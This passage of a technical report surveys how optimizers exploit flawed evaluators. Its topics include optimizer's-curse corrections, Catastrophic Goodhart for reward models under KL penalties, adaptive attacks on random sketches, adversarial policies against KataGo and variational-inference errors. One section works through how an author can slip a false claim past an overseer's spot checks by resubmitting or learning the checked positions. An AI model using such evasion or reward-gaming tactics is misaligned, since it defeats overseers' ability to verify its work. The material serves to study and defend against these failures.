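The simplest correction is to evaluate the winner again with new random draws. These draws had no influence on the choice, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the winner's true value. *Assortment Optimization and the Sample Average Approximation* (2025) uses a separate set of simulations to check how good an approximate solution is. A fresh evaluation also helps bound how much a better search could gain. The winner's true value cannot be above the true optimum. Mak and colleagues' result shows that the sampled optimum, averaged over several independent batches of scenarios, tends to be above the true optimum. Apart from sampling noise, the gap between the two estimates is therefore an upper limit on how far the winner falls short. If someone re-evaluates the top ten options and picks the best of them, the winner's new score will again tend to be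 too high, though by less.

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) addresses the case where no fresh data is available, and holding back observations for testing would leave fewer for making the decision. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which repeats the optimization once for each observation, with that observation left out, works well but takes a lot of computation. The criterion instead uses a single optimization to calculate roughly how much each observation shifted the decision towards doing well on that observation, and removes the resulting gain from the score. In the squared-distance example, the correction is about 2/N, which raises the estimate from 0.9 back to 1.1. In a test on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations, the uncorrected average was too optimistic and five-fold cross-validation too pessimistic, while the criterion was accurate enough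 to identify the best setting. It requires a formula for how the decision depends on the data, so it does not suit a black-box optimizer.

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is shrinkage, which combines each score with a prior estimate of what such options are usually worth. If true values have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and a score y has an error with standard deviation s, then under normal distributions the corrected estimate is

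$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(y-\mu)$$

This adjustment moves noisy scores most of the way to the mean but hardly changes precise ones. In the example with 1,000 candidates, it halves every score, so the same candidate wins, but its forecast falls from 4.6 to 2.3.

Shrinkage can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label of 50. The other nine labels are off by the difference between the rolls of two 20-sided dice, and they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Each of these nine boxes contains 45 coins, so a person who picks the box labelled 60 gets 5 fewer coins than the reliable box holds. The nine labels have a variance of about 72, and the dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5, so nearly all the variation is noise. With μ and τ estimated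 from the labels, shrinkage reduces the 60 to about 49, which is just below the reliable box's 50.

If the prior is right, the corrected numbers do not suffer from the same curse, although another commenter objects that they should because they are estimates too. A correct shrunken estimate is right on average among all options with the same score, so selecting by score does not bias it. An unbiased score lacks this protection because it is right on average only over repeated evaluations of the same option. But Ben-Haim asks where the prior comes from, and with a wrong one the bias can return. When there are many past results, one can estimate the prior from them. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, do this for product experiments at Meta, and report less bias and more accurate error ranges than existing methods, even when their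 modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's aim, such as estimating the winner's value accurately or minimising the loss from choosing wrongly.

### Heavy-tailed errors

With normal errors, an extreme error is about as rare as an equally extreme true value. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so huge values are uncommon but not extremely rare. Suppose true values are still normal, but each candidate has an independent, heavy-tailed error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Among a million candidates, the largest error is usually around 100, while the best true value is about 4.9. The winner is almost certainly chosen because of its error, and its true value is on average barely above that of a random pick. Searching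 a moderate number of candidates still improves the winner's average true value, but searching enough of them loses that improvement.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that heavy tails can also make a KL penalty fail, the usual method for keeping a language model close to its starting policy during training. They define the score as true utility plus error and prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. That policy produces very high scores slightly more often and is otherwise almost unchanged.

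For example, let the starting policy's scores be heavy-tailed, exceeding t with probability 1/t³. A new policy that scores above 1,000 once in 100 answers, instead of once in a billion, raises the average score by more than 10 points at a KL divergence of 0.15 from the starting policy. One that scores above a million once in 100,000 answers also raises the average by more than 10 points, with a divergence of only 0.0003. If the starting probability were e^(−t), the scores would not be heavy-tailed, and the divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

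If true utility is not heavy-tailed, a policy this close to the starting policy must have nearly the same average utility. Kwa and colleagues call the combination of an enormous score and no real improvement "catastrophic Goodhart". The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that under an ordinary penalty both the score and the divergence would grow, perhaps along with true utility. Bounding the score rules this problem out but can introduce another. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

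They also prove that if utility and error are independent, neither is heavy-tailed and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's utility grow without limit. This result depends on independence. Suppose utility is standard normal, options with utility between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The score is unbiased at every level of utility and no tail is heavy, yet an extremely high score nearly always belongs to an option with a utility of at most 1 and a large positive error. As the search intensifies, the winner's utility approaches 1 instead of growing without limit.

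*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the tail of the error distribution determines whether further optimization is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a harmful case, in which errors are heavy-tailed and the options with the largest errors tend to be the worst. In one version, the true value averages 1 over all options but about 0.0001 among those that score above 100.

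Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models are heavy-tailed. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) with each model and, for one of them, 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for one model on random tokens. They then used an attack algorithm to search for high-scoring inputs. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but they could not search all of the more than 10^2000 possible inputs. Since other researchers have measured overoptimization in reward models, Kwa and colleagues suspect that its main cause is dependence between error and utility.

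A later paper, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), responds by replacing KL with the Rényi divergence. KL averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become. The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages those ratios first and then takes the logarithm, which gives far more weight to rare outputs whose probability has increased enormously. The two policies above have KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003 but order-2 Rényi divergences of 11.5 and 18.4, so the penalty no longer vanishes.

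Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of heavy-tailed scores, limiting Rényi divergence also limits how far the average score can rise. In their experiments, with artificial heavy tails and with attacks on the reward, stronger versions of this limit kept the score closer to the true reward than KL did. Limiting the score's inflation does not by itself ensure that true value improves. They also derive a limit on how fast the highest of n scores can grow. Going from a thousand candidates to a million multiplies that limit by roughly 1.4 for normal tails, by 2 for exponential tails, and by 4 for a heavy tail that falls like e^(−√x).

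### What a bound on the error guarantees

If no option's score is off by more than e, picking the highest score loses at most 2e compared with picking the best option. Call the chosen option A and the best one B again. A's true value is at least A's score minus e. A's score is at least B's score, which is at least B's true value minus e. So A's true value is at least B's true value minus 2e. The loss reaches this limit if the true values are 0 and 2e, both options score e, and the tie-break selects the worse one. The guarantee holds for any number of candidates and any search method, including one that uses exact knowledge of the errors.

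A bound on the average error gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose the size of the error averages ε over the candidates that a generator produces. Best-of-n can select an option only if it appears among the n draws, which is at most n times as likely as its appearing in a single draw. The average size of the selected option's error is therefore at most nε. If scores run from 0 to 1, an average error of 0.01 gives a limit of 1 at n = 100, which is already the largest error possible on that scale.

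For the 100 plans at the start of this report, the selected plan's average error is close to the limit when n is small. The average error across all the plans is 0.08. With ten draws, the selected plan's average error is 0.76, nearly ten times as much. With 100 draws, it is about 5.1, or 63 times as much. The multiple is below 100 because some batches don't include the worthless plan.

Knowing more about the errors narrows the gap between the two guarantees. If the root-mean-square error is ε, applying the same argument to squared errors gives a limit of ε√n. If the errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, the limit is ε√(2 ln n), even if the errors are correlated.

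| What is known about the errors | Limit on the average overestimate with best-of-100 |
|---|---|
| No error exceeds 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Root-mean-square error of 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Average size of 0.01 | 1.00 |

Random sampling can, with high probability, bound the error of every plan at once. If each score is the average of N independent draws between 0 and 1, and the list of plans is fixed before the draws, about 61,000 draws per plan are enough to be 99% sure that none of 1,000 plans has an error above 0.01. For a million plans, about 96,000 draws per plan are enough. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, warn that bounds of this type can be much looser than a particular problem requires. With a learned reward model, repeated scoring cannot reduce the error bound like this, and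 the model's accuracy on test examples is an average that does not limit the error on any single plan.

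## When do evaluators that rely on random sampling fail?

The sampling bound at the end of the last section applies to a list of plans fixed before the sampling began. But an optimizer often chooses each option after receiving the evaluator's verdict on the previous one. Whether random sampling still works then depends mainly on when the evaluator makes its random choices and how many of the possible choices would expose a bad option.

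### Spot checks

Suppose a report contains ten claims, one of them false, and an overseer has time to check three. If she picks three at random after receiving the report, she misses the false claim 70% of the time. If the author can resubmit the report after a rejection, and she picks three new claims at random each time, the chance that at least one of three submissions passes is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%. This is the optimizer's curse again, since the author keeps the most favorable of several noisy verdicts. If she instead always checks claims 1, 4 and 8 and the author knows it, the author can put the false claim elsewhere and the report will always pass.

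Keeping the fixed positions secret does not help for long. An author who moves the false claim after each rejection gets a report through within three attempts 99.2% of the time, and always by the fourth. The author then knows a safe position and can use it in every later report. If the evaluator instead draws new positions at random for each check, a pass does not help the author predict the next ones. The chance that 20 consecutive reports with one false claim each would all pass is then less than 0.1%.

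Random checks are much better at catching common errors than rare ones. Three checks miss every false claim 47% of the time if two of the ten claims are false, but only 8% if five are. An author trying to deceive the overseer would therefore rely on a single false claim, which even nine checks miss 10% of the time. The overseer can also limit resubmissions or penalize rejected reports. With three checks, an author who includes a single false claim loses on average if the penalty for rejection is more than 2.33 times the gain from a pass.

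### Why adaptive queries break the guarantee

The usual guarantee for a random sample is that, for any given input, nearly all possible samples give an accurate answer. This does not imply that any one sample gives accurate answers for all inputs. Suppose the chance of a bad answer is at most one in a million for each input. If someone chooses 1,000 inputs before drawing the sample, the chance that any of the answers is bad is at most 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%.

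An adaptive query is an input chosen based on the evaluator's earlier answers. If every answer is yes or no, and a random sample has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a bad answer on any fixed input, then a strategy of ten adaptive queries can lead to 1,023 possible inputs, and the chance of a bad answer is at most about 0.1%. A strategy of 20 adaptive queries can lead to more than a million possible inputs, so the same calculation no longer guarantees anything. Although the optimizer makes only 20 queries, the earlier answers may lead it to the few inputs on which this particular sample fails.

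Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, describe a simple example. A program receives a long stream of numbers, cannot store them all, and keeps each one with a fixed probability. The optimizer can see whether the program kept the last number. It always submits the midpoint of a range, starting with the range from 0 to 1. If the program keeps the number, the optimizer moves to the upper half of the range, and otherwise to the lower half. The first six steps might look like this:

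| Number submitted | Does the program keep it? | Next range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Yes | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | No | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | No | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 0.28125 | Yes | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |
| 0.296875 | No | 0.28125 to 0.296875 |

The program has kept the two smallest of the six numbers. It always ends up with the smallest numbers, even though its random choices are fair, because each new number is larger than every number it has kept and smaller than every number it has discarded. If the program keeps 10% of 1,000 numbers, its sample consists of the smallest 100 or so. The sample's median is then around the 50th smallest number in the stream, although the true median is around the 500th. The attack needs an extra binary digit at every step, so it cannot continue for long if the inputs have limited precision.

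Their other example concerns a sketch, which is a small random summary of data too large to store. The AMS sketch, named after Alon, Matias and Szegedy, estimates the length of a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. It gives each position a random sign s, either +1 or −1, and stores only the signed sum. The square of that sum is an unbiased estimate of the squared length:

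$$\Big(\sum_i s_i x_i\Big)^2 = \sum_i x_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} s_i s_j x_i x_j$$

The last term averages zero over the random signs. For example, the list (3, 4) has a squared length of 25. The estimate is 49 if the two signs agree and 1 if they differ, so it averages 25. Practical versions average many such estimates, each with its own signs.

An optimizer can exploit the signs without seeing them. It starts with a 1 in the first position and zeros everywhere else, which gives an estimate of 1, and then changes the second position to a 1. The estimate rises to 4 if the two signs agree and falls to 0 if they differ. The optimizer keeps the change if the estimate rises, undoes it if the estimate falls, and repeats the test for each remaining position. After 1,000 positions, the list contains about 500 ones, all with the same sign. The true squared length is about 500, but the estimate is about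 500², or 250,000. Woodruff and Zhou outline a version that also works against an average of many estimates. In that version, the true squared length is at most n, while the estimate grows at least in proportion to n^1.5.

Like any hill-climbing search, the optimizer in this example keeps only the changes that raise its score. In *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, Ahmadian and Cohen (2024) warn that ordinary optimization could cause the same kind of failure by accident. They study sketches that count distinct items, such as the different visitors to a website. These sketches assign each item a random number and store only the lowest numbers, which tend to be lower when the set of items is larger.

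In this attack, the optimizer queries the sizes of many random sets and, for each item, averages the answers for the sets that contain it. It then builds a set from the items with the highest or lowest averages. Against HyperLogLog++, the most widely used sketch of this kind, 4k queries to a sketch of k values were enough to make the count about 40% too high or too low. The queries did not depend on earlier answers, so a log of normal queries might be enough to build such a set.

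### How many queries can a random sketch answer?

The number of queries that a sketch can answer accurately depends on its size, k, and on how the evaluator uses it. For a fixed level of accuracy, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the known guarantees are:

| Type of query | How the evaluator answers | Number of accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | From one sketch | Exponential in k |
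| Adaptive | From a fresh sketch each time | About k |
| Adaptive | From reused sketches, with privacy noise | About k² |

In the second row, the evaluator divides its k numbers among many small independent sketches and discards each one after a single answer, so an evaluator with a fixed stock of sketches eventually runs out. Yahoo's Predictalot market similarly drew new samples to set the price it charged.

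The third row relies on differential privacy, a way of adding noise to answers so that changing any one record in a database barely affects the probability of any answer. Here the records are the evaluator's random sketches. The evaluator calculates an estimate from each sketch and reports a noisy median. With about k sketches, each one influences the answer by about one part in k. The leaks from different answers partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so Q answers reveal an amount proportional to √Q/k about any one sketch, which stays small until Q approaches k².

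Even a noisy evaluator must leak some information if its answers are useful. *Tricking the Hashing Trick* (Cohen, Nelson et al., 2022) demonstrates this for CountSketch, which detects unusually large entries in a long list. Each query in the attack contains one entry of varying size plus random noise. In the sketch, some of the noise happens to look slightly like a large entry in that position. Any correct evaluator is then slightly more likely to report one. The optimizer adds up the noise from queries that produced a report and subtracts the noise from the others.

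Over r queries, the misleading part of the total grows in proportion to r, while the total's length grows only in proportion to √r, so the sketch eventually indicates a large entry where there is none. If the sketch's size is proportional to ℓ, this takes about ℓ queries when the evaluator answers in the standard way. About ℓ² queries are enough even when its answers reveal as little as possible while remaining correct.

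*No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (Cohen and Stemmer, 2026) proves that no way of estimating a list's length from a fixed linear sketch can beat the k² limit by more than logarithmic factors. A linear sketch stores k weighted sums of the entries, and "fixed" means that the weights never change. The optimizer sees only the answers. The evaluator has unlimited computing power and can change its method after every answer. It knows the weights, the optimizer's algorithm, all earlier queries, and the probability distribution of the next query. Its only restriction is that it must answer each query from the sketch, without seeing the list.

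Each query in the attack consists of a signal, which the evaluator must classify as low or high, plus random noise. Correct answers are slightly correlated with the noise, which helps the optimizer find the kinds of noise that obscure the signal in the sketch. The optimizer then adds more noise of those kinds and less of the others, so the total amount hardly changes. Eventually lists of clearly different lengths produce overlapping sketches. If the evaluator makes many mistakes before then, the optimizer has already succeeded. With probability at least 90%, the optimizer ends up with a batch of queries on which the share of wrong answers is arbitrarily close to one half, about what random guessing would produce.

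More accurate answers leak more information. If the evaluator's relative error must be below roughly α, the attack takes about k + α²k² queries, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For k = 10,000, this is around 100 million queries if α is close to 1, but around 20,000 if α is 1%. The best general defences that treat every query the same way are guaranteed to withstand only about α⁴k² queries. At α = 10%, this leaves a hundredfold gap between these defences and the known attacks. A defence that keeps track of earlier queries closes this gap for large enough sketches.

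The theorem does not cover several situations that matter in practice. The attack needs lists that vary in more than 40k positions. If a list can vary in only k known positions, a suitable sketch determines it completely, so there is no error to exploit. The theorem also does not apply to an evaluator that replaces its sketch during use. Woodruff and Zhou describe methods for data that only accumulates, where a rounded answer rarely changes. For example, a count that rises from one to a billion doubles about 30 times. An evaluator that reports the count to within a factor of two can switch to a new sketch at each doubling, so it needs about 30 sketches however many queries it receives.

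The k² limit comes from missing information, so extra computing power does not raise it. The limit does not apply to an overseer who still has the whole report and picks new claims to check each time. An overseer who judges every submission from the same compressed summary is closer to the situation the theorem covers. Cohen and Stemmer suggest a parallel with a neural network whose early layer compresses the input and stays fixed while developers retrain the later layers. They have no comparable theorem for learned models, and they leave other tasks and nonlinear sketches as open problems.

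### A random test that works on every input

The Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is prime, shows that random sampling can remain reliable even when an optimizer chooses the input. Each round uses a random number called a base. A prime passes with every base, while a composite (non-prime) number fails with at least three quarters of them. After t rounds with independent random bases, any odd composite number has at most a 4^−t chance of passing. With 20 rounds, this chance is less than one in a trillion, so someone who submitted a million composite numbers would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting any through.

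The primality test's error bound holds even if an adversary picks the number, because the test selects its bases afterwards and every composite number fails with most bases. Spot-checking a report offers no similar guarantee, since a report may have only one false claim in ten, and most spot checks would then miss it. Sampling is reliable against an optimizer when even the best-disguised bad option fails a large share of the possible checks.

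The guarantee disappears if the optimizer can predict the bases. In *Prime and Prejudice*, Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) produced composite numbers that always passed the tests in several widely used cryptographic libraries. They also produced 2,048-bit composite numbers that passed OpenSSL's default test with probability 1/16, although the advertised figure was 2^−80. OpenSSL did use random bases, but it ran only two rounds for numbers of that size. Two rounds are enough for randomly generated numbers, because composite numbers that often pass are extremely rare. For a number that an adversary has chosen, only the bound of 4^−2, or 1/16, applies.

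### Go programs and tree search

In the board game Go, players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program at the time of the studies below. Its evaluator is a neural network that proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Monte Carlo tree search then explores possible continuations and averages the network's estimates over the positions it reaches. Despite the name, KataGo's search does not play random games to the end. Because the network both guides the search and scores the positions, the samples are not independent of its mistakes. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, which are roughly the number of positions examined before each move.

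In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. Its first successful trick was to get KataGo to pass, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. This won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After KataGo's last move in 250 such games, the network always estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99.5%, but KataGo won only 1.2% of them. Once KataGo was given a rule that prevented early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

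The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and found a different weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary plays badly in general and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the technique from the adversary's games and won 14 out of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server.

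The adversary won less often when KataGo searched more, but it still won most games. It won 97% of games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. In samples of 50 games, it won 82% at a million visits per move and 72% at ten million. Searching ten million visits would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

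Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had started some of its training games from positions with dangerous rings. The researchers themselves alternated nine rounds of training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, the design behind most language models. In every case, they could train a new adversary that won many games:

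| Version of the Go program | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023, after five months of training on rings | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023, after a year of it | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024, after 1.4 years of it | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 visits |
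| Transformer network | – | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Different adversaries produced these results, so the higher figures for later networks do not mean that KataGo became weaker. The defences worked against the attacks that KataGo had seen in training. For example, the May 2023 network, using only 32 visits per move, won all 50 games against the original ring adversary. But small changes to the size and contents of the ring made the attack work again, although a human player would find the new versions no harder to counter. The newest network tested is from May 2024, so these tests do not measure how well current networks would do.

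The failure of the search is hard to separate from that of the network, because the search depends on the network at every step. With unlimited search, KataGo would follow every line to the end of the game without using the network's estimates. Wang and colleagues tested how far realistic amounts of search reduce its reliance on those estimates. In each of ten games that KataGo lost, they found the last position from which it could still have won. It chose a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000.

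The adversary in those games had trained only against opponents with little search. A later version trained against much deeper search and set traps that took longer to close. On average, the capture came 8.4 moves after KataGo's decisive mistake, compared with 6.4 for the earlier version. If there were ten plausible moves at every turn, two extra moves would multiply the number of continuations by 100. KataGo lost games to the later version when searching with a million visits per move. Given a billion visits to find the right move in five positions from those games, it chose a losing move in all five.

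A second weakness, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, is easier to fix with search. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones because its network fails to account for a rule against repeating earlier positions. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it became much less effective with more search. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a blog post about the study, a KataGo developer explains that the network's blind spot is only two or three moves deep. Changing the rule barely affects the network's output in these positions, which suggests that the network never learned when the rule matters.

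The same developer attributes the ring attack to a lack of training examples. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and rings are rare in those games. There are also a vast number of ring positions, because the size of the ring, the groups inside it and the stones around it can all vary. Each adversary finds one or two that work and gains nothing by finding others, so training against it leaves most of the weaknesses in place. The transformer also failed, so the convolutional design is unlikely to be the main cause. On this evidence, the error comes from the network, and search corrects it only if the consequences appear within the moves it examines.

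More training might still solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues found that defending KataGo against any particular attack takes relatively little computation, and they think that training against enough attacks might make it fully robust. Finding the attacks is harder, and took 18 times as much computation as the defence in their nine-round experiment. Their defences did make new attacks require more computation. After the nine rounds, one adversary trained with 5% of the defended program's computation won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

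## What errors do variational and other fast Bayesian approximations leave open?

Extra computation cannot fully correct variational inference if its family of distributions is too simple, just as deeper search could not fully make up for the errors in KataGo's network. People mostly use variational inference to approximate a posterior, the probability of each possible explanation z given the data x. By Bayes' rule, the posterior p(z | x) equals p(z, x) divided by p(x). The denominator, called the evidence, is the total probability of the data under all explanations, and it often has too many terms to add up.

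Within the chosen family, the algorithm looks for the member q with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. As Blei and colleagues explain, it cannot calculate that divergence, because the formula includes the evidence. But the evidence is the same for every q, so the algorithm can leave it out and maximize the rest, which is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\text{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(z,x)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z)] = \log p(x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)$$

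A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO is never above the log evidence. Suppose a machine makes a strange noise. The joint probability of a worn bearing and the noise is 0.03, and that of a good bearing and the noise is 0.01. The evidence is therefore 0.04, its natural logarithm is −3.22, and the posterior probability of wear is 75%. If the only q available gives each explanation 50%, the ELBO is −3.36, and the shortfall of 0.14 is the KL divergence from q to the posterior.

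### How a lower bound can favour the worse model

Statisticians also use the ELBO to compare models, on the assumption that a model with higher evidence will have a higher bound. This fails if the gaps differ enough:

| Model | Log evidence | Gap (KL divergence) | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −9.5 | 1.5 | −11.0 |
| B | −10.0 | 0.2 | −10.2 |

The data are about 1.6 times as probable under model A, but model B has the higher bound. Blei and colleagues say that choosing models by the bound sometimes works in practice but has no justification in theory.

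The same thing can happen when an algorithm fits a model's parameters. The most common family of approximations, called mean-field, treats the unknown quantities as independent. For two normally distributed unknowns with posterior correlation ρ, the best mean-field ELBO is lower than the log probability of the data by −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is zero without correlation and 0.83 at ρ = 0.9. If a parameter controls the correlation, maximizing the ELBO can select the uncorrelated setting even when the data are twice as probable under the correlated one.

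Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, showed that fitted parameters are biased towards values where the variational bound on the likelihood is tight. A more elaborate approximation does not necessarily reduce this bias, because the bias depends on how the gap between the bound and the likelihood changes with the parameters. A large gap causes no bias if it is the same for all parameter values. In some of their models, mean-field produced less bias than approximations that kept more of the correlations. Cheema, in *Understanding Local Linearisation in Variational Gaussian Process State Space Models*, found the reverse for another type of time-series model, in which mean-field leads to excessive bias in the estimated noise.

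Lower bounds can misrank options, but their errors are always pessimistic. An option chosen by its lower bound is worth at least its score, and it falls short of the best option by at most the best option's gap, meaning the difference between its true value and its bound. Outer relaxations have optimistic errors because they replace a hard maximization with one over a larger, simpler set, which can only raise the maximum. For example, if you split three people into two teams, at most two of the three pairs can be on opposite teams, but a relaxation that only checks each pair separately allows all three to be. The price constraints in Dudík and colleagues' market maker are also an outer relaxation. If an evaluator ranks options by such upper bounds, the loss can be as large as the chosen option's gap, and a search for high scores favours options with large gaps.

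### Intervals that are too narrow

Variational methods can underestimate risk even when they give a lower bound on the evidence. Suppose two unknowns each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If you knew one of them exactly, the other would have a variance of 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. The mean-field approximation gives each unknown this variance even though you know neither, which is only 19% of the true variance. The KL divergence it minimizes heavily penalizes putting probability where the posterior has almost none, so the approximation shrinks to fit inside the narrow ridge that the two correlated unknowns form.

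Now suppose an overseer approves any option whose estimated chance of exceeding a safety limit is at most 5%, and the quantity that matters is one of these unknowns. The approximate standard deviation is 0.44, so an option passes if its mean is at least 0.72 below the limit. The true standard deviation is 1, so the true chance of exceeding the limit can be as high as 24%. A stricter rule helps less than one would expect, especially if the correlation is stronger:

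| Estimated risk the rule allows | Highest true risk at correlation 0.9 | Highest true risk at correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 41% |
| 1% | 16% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 33% |

An optimizer that looks for options that pass will therefore tend to find ones whose risks are strongly correlated.

Mean-field can also overstate risk. If the two unknowns are the returns on two investments, buying both has a variance of 3.8, while buying one and betting against the other has a variance of 0.2. The approximation gives 0.38 for both, so a fund manager who maximizes expected return under a limit on this estimate has no reason to hedge, even though the unhedged position has 19 times the variance of the hedged one.

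These errors matter less if the evaluator uses only the approximation's central estimate. In the example with two unknowns, the mean is exactly right. *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) proves that, for a class of models with hidden variables, mean-field parameter estimates are essentially as accurate as the best standard estimates given enough data. Blei and colleagues cite several studies in which variational inference predicted new data about as well as slower methods.

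### Small changes to the data

Amortized inference saves time by training a neural network to produce the posterior directly. Researchers simulate many pairs of parameters and data, and train the network to predict the parameters from the data. After training, computing the posterior for a new observation takes a single pass through the network. The result can be accurate for typical data but badly wrong for data that someone has chosen to cause errors.

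Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, searched for the small change to an observation that moved a neural network's posterior furthest, measured by KL divergence. They trained networks on 100,000 simulations for each of six tasks and attacked 10,000 new observations. On every task except a simple linear one, the attack moved the posterior several orders of magnitude further than random noise of the same size did. Larger changes made the posteriors confident in the wrong parameter values. In one case, simulations from the network's posterior for a neuron produced two voltage spikes, although the recording had only one.

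A small change to the data could also change the exact posterior, so Gloeckler and colleagues ran MCMC on some of the tasks and confirmed that the network's posterior was far from the true one for the altered data. Networks of different designs were vulnerable to different changes, which also suggests that the attacks exploited the approximation rather than the underlying problem.

Their defence adds a penalty during training for posteriors that change sharply when the data change slightly. It worked about as well as training on attacked examples, which can require ten times as much computation. But it made training about four times slower than with no defence and made the posteriors wider than they should be. Averaging several networks barely helped. The attack used the network's gradients, so these results apply most directly to an optimizer that can influence the data and inspect the evaluator.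 Gloeckler and colleagues did not train their networks on the ELBO and left attacks on amortized variational inference to future work.

*Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) notes that adversarial inputs easily fool neural networks with approximate posteriors over their weights, even though the exact posterior has robustness guarantees under idealized conditions.

Later defences have stronger theory but mostly address a different threat. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) proposes a way to avoid the loss of accuracy, based on a consequence of Bayes' rule. The prior times the likelihood, divided by the posterior, equals the evidence, which is the same for every parameter value. Training can therefore penalize any variation in this ratio across parameter values, even on real data whose parameters are unknown.

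*Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (Bharti, Dellaporta and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that an amortized method can withstand outliers. The method gives extreme data points less weight. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) keeps the trained network unchanged and adjusts the data summary it receives, so that the summary implies data close to those observed. The paper also proves robustness when the data differ from the simulations. Neither result settles how these methods would do against Gloeckler and colleagues' attack, because a small change spread over the whole observation is harder to recognize than an outlier from a faulty instrument.

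### When the approximation decides which data arrive

Thompson sampling is a method for repeatedly choosing between options of unknown value, such as two designs for a web page. In each round, the learner draws one possible set of values from the posterior, picks the best option in that draw, and updates the posterior with the result. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. With an exact posterior and under standard conditions, regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T, so the average loss per round approaches zero.

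*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) proves that a small, constant error in the posterior can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose option A is better, but the prior gives a 99% chance that B is. An approximation that drops the remaining 1% has a KL divergence of only 0.01 from the posterior, measured in the direction that variational inference uses, but a learner that relies on it always chooses B. If results from B give no information about which option is better, the exact posterior stays at 99%, so the same approximation keeps the error at 0.01 and the learner never tries A.

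With the KL divergence measured in the opposite direction, an error of 0.01 can make the learner choose the worse option in about 1% of rounds forever. If the options differ by 0.1 points, the learner loses about 1,000 points over a million rounds.

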